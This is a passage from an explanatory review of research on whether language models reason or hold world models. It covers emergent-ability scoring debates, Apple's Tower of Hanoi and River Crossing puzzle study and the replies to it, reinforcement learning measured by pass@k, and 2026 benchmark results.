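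Removing the ten most active patterns at each point in the text had similarly uneven effects. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the highest setting its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. It did much better on GSM8K problems when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this to the model not having to hold the steps in its activations once it has written them down. This explanation also fits the results for long nested sentences, where extended thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet so much.

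#### How explicit this is

These patterns are explicit to some extent, because researchers can read them as a list of words, swap one word for another, and find that the model uses the new word in answering several kinds of question. Nobody designed this part of the network, so it is too simple to say that a language model has no explicit representations because its developers never built any.

It's still far from being a record of the facts. Only about 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Each one stands for a single token, and a list of words such as "car", "home" and "wash" doesn't specify where the car is. The researchers acknowledge this limit and have extensions for longer phrases, but a phrase isn't necessarily a fact about the world either. They tested only Anthropic's models, although *A global workspace in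 language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the work, announces code that other researchers can use on open models.

The study suggests how a model could have a fact and not use it. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right point, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. So information that would otherwise stay in a specialised part of the network can enter this shared form when the model is asked about it.

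The same thing may happen with the car wash. Jo's follow-up question to Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the workspace study, might have brought the car's location into the shared form, while the original question brought in only the short distance. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by comparing the lens output before and after the follow-up.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun's argument is about predicting the results of actions, which a model doesn't have to do to recall the capital of Texas. *From Word to World* (Yixia Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on such predictions in five text environments. The model receives an action instead of choosing one, and has to predict the state that follows. In a simulated house, for example, it might have to predict what a person would see after opening the fridge.

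With enough training, the models learned how the environments behave, and they improved steadily with more data and larger networks. Checking actions with such a model improved GPT-4o's results by 5.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In SciWorld, which involves simple science experiments, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) did 15% better when it started from a model trained this way.

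These results count against the claim that a system which predicts tokens can't predict states, since the states here are made of tokens. But the models were trained specifically on the results of actions, so their success doesn't show that ordinary text teaches the same thing. The gains also depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training covered, which resembles the findings on the taxi networks. The evidence is behavioural and includes no intervention on the models' internal states.

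Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, borrowed a test from research on how people imagine machines. They showed language models diagrams of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, meaning how many times the system multiplies the force of a pull. The models gave the exact answer only slightly more often than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. They took account of the number of ropes and pulleys and ignored the irrelevant details, such as the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling, whereas many models failed to ignore the irrelevant detail about the five small kiwis.

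It isn't strong evidence of a mental model of pulleys, however. In a simple system, the mechanical advantage equals the number of stretches of rope that hold up the load, so a model could estimate it by counting, without imagining anything move. Robertson and Wolff's second test is harder to pass by counting. They compared a working system with a fake one whose parts weren't connected, and the models correctly gave the working system the higher mechanical advantage 84% of the time. But in their explanations, the models assumed that the parts of both systems were connected.

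Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may have an internal model of the pulleys that their explanations don't draw on. Claude's false account of how it adds makes this plausible. But Robertson and Wolff studied only the models' answers, so a cue in the drawings could also explain the 84%. For example, the fake systems may look less like textbook pulley diagrams. Intervening on an internal representation of whether the parts are connected would help distinguish these possibilities.

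### Environments with unknown rules

Pulleys and online shops appear in training data. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead tests systems in environments they haven't seen before, where they must work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve every environment, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.5%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had two scores from the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness adapted to the provider. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and passes information between them. The standard one works the same way for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The adapted one uses OpenAI's context-management features, which control what a model keeps from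 earlier steps and in what form.

The same model got both scores, so the difference of 37 points comes from the software around it. A likely reason is that exploring an environment produces a long history, and a model that loses track of what it has tried has to discover the same rules again. If so, GPT-6 Astra could already work out most of the rules, but with the standard harness it lacked a good record of its discoveries. This supports part of Marcus's argument, because a more stable record seems to help a great deal. It also suggests that the record needn't be a database that a programmer builds for each domain.

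Memorised answers can't easily explain even the lower score, because the environments were new. Heuristics for exploring games could still account for some of that score, and neither score measures what the network represented while it played.

### When heuristics amount to a world model

Whether a large enough set of heuristics is a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Many sets of heuristics would meet this definition, including the two rules that Claude uses for 36 + 59. The definition is too broad to settle the dispute about misleading prompts, because a network could meet it and still have no usable representation of where the car is.

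How the heuristics fit together matters more than how many there are. Suppose a story has ten objects, each of which is either in the kitchen or in the garden. There are

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible situations. A network with a separate rule for each situation would need 1,024 rules, and it would have no answer for a situation missing from its training data. A network could instead have ten small rules that each keep track of one object, along with others that use the results. It would still consist entirely of simple rules, but it would handle situations it had never met. By the broad definition it would have a world model, because its rules maintain a description of the state and use it to predict.

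The two networks would give the same answers to familiar questions, so researchers could test a network by changing one fact inside it and then asking several questions, only some of which depend on that fact. If each question has its own rule, the change will affect one answer and leave the other dependent answers out of date. If the questions share a representation, all the dependent answers should change and the rest should stay the same.

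The swap from France to China is a small version of this test. Overall, 76 of 192 trials succeeded, but it is more informative to know how often all the answers about one country changed together. If four answers each changed 40% of the time, independently, all four would change in only about 2.5% of swaps. A much higher rate would be evidence of a shared representation, although the answers would also succeed or fail together if the swap were too weak for some countries.

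For the car wash question, researchers could train a probe to detect whether the network represents the car as at home or already at the car wash. They could then switch that representation and ask whether the user should walk or drive there, whether the driveway is empty, and how the user can get home afterwards. They could also ask the price of a wash, which should stay the same. If only the advice about walking changed, the network would probably have a rule for that question. Correct changes in all of the first three answers would mean it has something much closer to a model of where the car is.

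## Abilities that appear suddenly and puzzles on which they collapse

Besides changing one fact inside a network to test how it answers a particular question, researchers have measured how accuracy changes as models or problems get bigger. In 2022, a team mostly from Google reported that some abilities, including several kinds of arithmetic, are missing from small language models and appear suddenly in large ones. In 2025, a team from Apple reported that reasoning models solve small versions of a puzzle but fail completely on larger ones. Google's result suggested that reasoning emerges once a model is big enough, and Apple's suggested that it is superficial. Critics replied that the scoring had created much of the effect in both cases.

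### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the ability. As models grow, accuracy stays close to random guessing and then rises steeply.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA in versions with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking for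 a chain of thought helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

One of their examples, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is evidence against the claim that predicting text can't produce certain abilities. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or its training to predict the next word might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and training but 540 billion parameters, later did clearly better than chance, so the obstacle was GPT-3's size rather than its training to predict text.

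Wei and colleagues don't think each ability needs a fixed number of parameters. For example, training on instructions made LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. But other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the right answer has $L$ tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

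$$\underbrace{p \times p \times \dots \times p}_{L \text{ times}} = p^L.$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer with ten tokens, the two measures give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Accuracy on each token ($p$) | Whole answer right ($p^{10}$) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
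| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises steadily as models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But on a test that counts only perfect answers, scores stay near zero until $p$ is quite high, then rise steeply. Small tests exaggerate this jump. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so it will seem to lack the ability.

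Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As the models got larger, their scores jumped when the researchers counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

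The tokens of a sum aren't independent, since one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this, but the accuracy of the GPT-3 models still fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Other researchers had identified emergent abilities there, and over 92% of these appeared under two of its 39 scoring rules. One rule accepts only answers that match the correct text exactly, and the other counts a multiple-choice answer as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The team also created a fake emergent ability in networks that read handwritten digits. The networks improved gradually with size, but their performance seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several digits in a row correctly.

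#### Multiple-choice questions

Wei and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that small models' probabilities for the right answers improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed close to chance. But they called the scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only chooses an option, so errors can't add up over a long answer.

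Multiple-choice scoring can still make gradual progress look sudden, because an answer counts as correct only once the right option becomes the most probable. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 30% to 34% while the most tempting wrong option falls from 36% to 32%. The score for that question goes from zero to one. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far LaMDA's probabilities were from the correct answers, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. This threshold alone doesn't explain a jump on a whole test, though, because different questions would normally cross it at different model sizes. The total score jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size.

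The argument that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored works best for exact arithmetic. Exact scoring is still reasonable there, because somebody adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right. The argument also doesn't show that the arithmetic is superficial, because accuracy on each token might rise smoothly whether a network is gradually improving a sound method or collecting more heuristics.

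### Jumps that remain under other scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Later studies found some jumps that remain even when scoring gives partial credit.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models' test results during training with their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exam questions, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The pattern appeared in accuracy, in the probability of the right answer, and in the measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps.

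*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a related result for small networks that had to add longer numbers than those in their training data. The researchers trained the networks repeatedly from different random starting points and scored each by its largest error on any token, a measure that can change gradually. The scores still fell into two groups with few in between, apparently because some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others hadn't.

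Even a sharp jump in ability may be predictable. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded when models from four families first passed a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The models learned to copy text first and to do multi-step arithmetic late. They usually learned a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after its parts. The researchers could predict a combined task's learning curve from the models' internal representations of the tasks, without testing the model on that task during training (average $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model).

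The scoring may again partly explain the order. The researchers counted only exact answers, and a two-step task requires both steps to be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets both right 64% of the time, so it will reach a fixed threshold later on the combination than on each step, even if it has nothing new to learn. The order was also consistent only when the researchers used a fixed threshold, not when they measured each model against its own best score.

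The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concluded that the choice of scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a change in how the network works. The small addition networks are the most promising place to look, because researchers could examine a network from each group and compare how the networks add.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

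In 2023, Lu and colleagues offered another explanation, attributing many supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which the model works out the task from solved examples in the prompt. Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected include such examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly says that some of these abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and inferring the task from examples. It recommends testing models with examples, without them, and with instructions only.

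Large models may simply be better at picking up a task from examples. That single improvement would make them seem to acquire arithmetic, unscrambling words and transcribing pronunciation all at once, so fewer separate abilities would be emerging than it appears. But inferring a rule from two examples is itself a kind of reasoning, so this explanation doesn't show that the models' success is superficial. It also can't account for what current reasoning models do when given a hard question without examples.

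### Apple's four puzzles

Several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic also worked on the paper that started the second dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
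- **Checker Jumping:** Swap red and blue checkers in a row with one gap. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** Get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top ones.

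The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others, with 25 runs of each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The prompt stated the rules, so the models didn't need any unstated facts.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size $n$ | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
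| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to $n$ | 30 blocks for DeepSeek R1, which solved 44% of puzzles with 4 |

On the easiest puzzles, models without extended thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest ones.

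The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter again close to the size where the models began to fail, even though they were mostly far below their length limit. This shortening was clearest in o3-mini and less so in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. As further evidence, they report that the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. They had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one.

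For the Tower of Hanoi this is a fair test, because the method determines every move. It's much less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the method is to try possible moves and go back when one leads nowhere. The model still has to do the whole search.

### A small error rate and a long puzzle

The formula $p^L$ applies to Apple's puzzles too. To move $n$ discs in the Tower of Hanoi, one moves the top $n-1$ discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the $n-1$ discs on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves,

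$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disc. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have these chances of finishing:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model that is equally reliable on every move can seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle as the number of discs rises from eight to twelve. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve only about 3% of those with nine discs, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 25 runs.

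Shojaee and colleagues answered part of this objection in a revised version of their paper. If random choices between tokens caused the errors, always picking the most likely token should help. They tried this with DeepSeek R1, and the model collapsed slightly earlier, at eight discs. This rules out random token choice as the source of the small errors, but a model can also calculate a wrong move without any randomness.

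The location of the errors is better evidence against constant small slips. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant error rate of about 2% per move would produce this, but a model with that rate would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The first 31 moves with eight discs are the same as the whole five-disc solution, apart from the names of the pegs. So either the larger puzzle made the model less reliable from the start, or the model broke down soon after the part it could do.

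The scoring therefore explains why accuracy should fall steeply at some size, but not why it fell as early as it did. The models may have lost track of which discs were on which pegs. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on a puzzle with seven discs. The model's first 22 moves were correct. It then tried to move disc 5 onto disc 3, made more illegal moves, and reported after 63 of the 127 moves that all the discs were in place. Song and colleagues cite evidence that earlier information disrupts recall of later updates far more in language models than in people. Such disruption would make it much harder to track positions in a puzzle where every move changes them.

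### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and makes three main objections.

One possible explanation is that the models reached their output limit. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full list of moves for about 12 discs. Somebody who repeated the Tower of Hanoi test got an answer stating that the pattern continues and that the list would stop there to keep the answer short. But the list for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves around move 40.

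Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. This was a mistake, and they removed those cases, but they replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

His third objection is that a list of moves is the wrong kind of answer. A full list for 15 discs would have 32,767 moves. When he asked instead for a program that prints the solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. He says he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

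Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the situation to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, where using software would defeat the purpose. Both sides have a point, because the two tests measure different things. A correct program shows that a model can produce the general method, perhaps from memory, while a correct list of moves shows that it can apply the method as the position keeps changing. Somebody could easily be good at one and bad at the other. A person who wrote out 255 moves without looking at the discs would probably make mistakes too, although Apple didn't test any people.

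Marcus, who defended the Apple paper, pointed out that a computer program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. This fits his view that language models need explicit records, since a conventional program keeps an accurate record of which disks are on each peg. The example is less helpful for deciding whether a model reasons, because a program can solve the puzzle without understanding it.

Lawsen also objects to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but the next one is always easy to determine. River Crossing has many possible moves at each step, and most don't lead to a solution. This could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues prefer the explanation that the models have seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these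 are rare on the web.

### Repeating the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times.

In one test on the Tower of Hanoi, researchers asked the model for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position in each new prompt, so it never had to write a long answer. Its success rate still fell as they added discs, and it failed at around eight. The output limit therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model also wrote less per request once the puzzle was too hard for it, so the shorter chains of thought that Apple reported aren't just a way of avoiding long answers.

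Splitting the puzzle into separate requests doesn't stop small errors from adding up, because a mistake in any request still ruins the attempt. Adding a second model didn't help either. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

The River Crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with puzzles that use a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models in Apple's study failed to solve. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

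The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. Two pairs cross together, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everybody is across. The solver must still make all 197 crossings without a mistake. The eight-disc Tower of Hanoi needs only slightly more moves, yet the same model usually failed at it, so length alone can't explain the difference. The river puzzle repeats one short routine, while the Tower of Hanoi requires the solver to work from a new arrangement of discs at every step.

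The result also weakens Apple's general conclusion. A collapse at 11 crossings looked like a basic inability to respect constraints, but another reasoning model available at the time did not have the same problem. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Chain of thought outside the training data

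Apple's suggestion that the models had seen too few river puzzles resembles a claim Zhao and colleagues made in August 2025. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models' chains of thought worked on problems like those in training, but failed when the researchers changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a reproduction of patterns from training rather than general reasoning.

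Controlling the training data is a big advantage, because nobody outside the companies knows what a commercial model was trained on. But as with the taxi networks, what a small network learns depends heavily on its training data, so its failure is weak evidence about a large model trained on thousands of kinds of problems.

The explanation that models fail outside their training data can also be made to fit any result. If a model fails on a puzzle, one can say the puzzle was unfamiliar, and if it succeeds, one can say its training data contained something similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 actors and 100 agents, although people are unlikely to have posted many solutions of that size. The routine it used also works for much smaller groups, but applying a routine to an unseen size is a large part of what people mean by generalising. To test the explanation on a large model, researchers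 would have to say in advance which problems count as unfamiliar.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. This could teach a model new ways of reasoning, or only make it more likely to use the ones it already has.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly does the latter. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a chance $q$ of solving a problem on each attempt, then

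$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Suppose a reasoning model solves a problem 60% of the time, and the base model it was built from solves it 5% of the time. On a single attempt, the reasoning model is 12 times as likely to succeed. With 100 attempts, even the base model succeeds 99.4% of the time, so the difference almost disappears. Yue and colleagues found that the scores of the two kinds of model converged as the number of attempts increased, which suggests that the base models could already reach most of the solutions.

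This measure can overstate a weak model's ability. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. A fair comparison would also check whether the reasoning behind the answer was sound.

Apple's results only partly support Yue and colleagues. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without extended thinking the same total number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. The 2025 competition may have needed more reasoning, or the models may have seen fewer of its problems in training. People found it easier than the 2024 one, which makes contamination of the older problems quite plausible. On the puzzles, where contamination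 is less of a concern, the reasoning models did better at medium sizes even with equal numbers of tokens.

That doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has had the same training whether its extended thinking is on or off. Researchers at Nvidia gave a more direct reply in 2025, reporting that a model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer could solve some kinds of problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

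People who cite Yue and colleagues' result as evidence that reasoning models don't really reason need a separate argument that the models' solutions are unsound. If reinforcement learning only brings out solutions that were already within reach, then the earlier training, which consists mainly of predicting text, must have made them reachable. This is a problem for the view that predicting text can produce only an imitation of reasoning. If reinforcement learning does add new methods, then it is no longer accurate to object that language models are trained "only" to predict text.

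### FrontierMath and the superficial view in 2026

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is its hardest part and contains research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had fixed or removed faulty problems in between, but corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

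This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the superficial view, that models match a problem to a similar one and copy its steps. Research-level problems are difficult because no worked example shows the whole solution. It also causes trouble for the idea that errors must pile up in long chains of reasoning. If a solution had 100 essential steps and the model couldn't correct itself, solving 97.6% of such problems would require an accuracy of

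$$0.976^{1/100} \approx 0.9998$$

on each step. Either current models are extremely reliable at each step, or they find and fix many of their own mistakes, which Apple's researchers thought the models of 2025 could do only to a limited extent.

A defender of the superficial view could still reply that FrontierMath checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes find by testing cases and guessing a pattern it can't prove. They could also point out that OpenAI, which made GPT-6 Astra, paid for the benchmark to be created and has had access to many of its problems. That isn't evidence that the company trained on them, but an equally high score on new problems would be more convincing.

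The best reply is that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can check millions of answers, so developers can train a model on a wide range of problems and reward the steps that work. Everyday advice is much harder to check. A model might therefore reason very well in mathematics and programming but still rely on heuristics when asked about a car wash. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that same month partly fits this explanation.

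But this is a much weaker claim than Apple's title suggests. On this view, a language model can reason, but the ability doesn't carry over well to subjects where training gives little feedback. Researchers could test this. If developers found an easy way to check answers to questions with hidden constraints and trained a model on some kinds of constraint, the model should improve on those kinds and hardly at all on the others.
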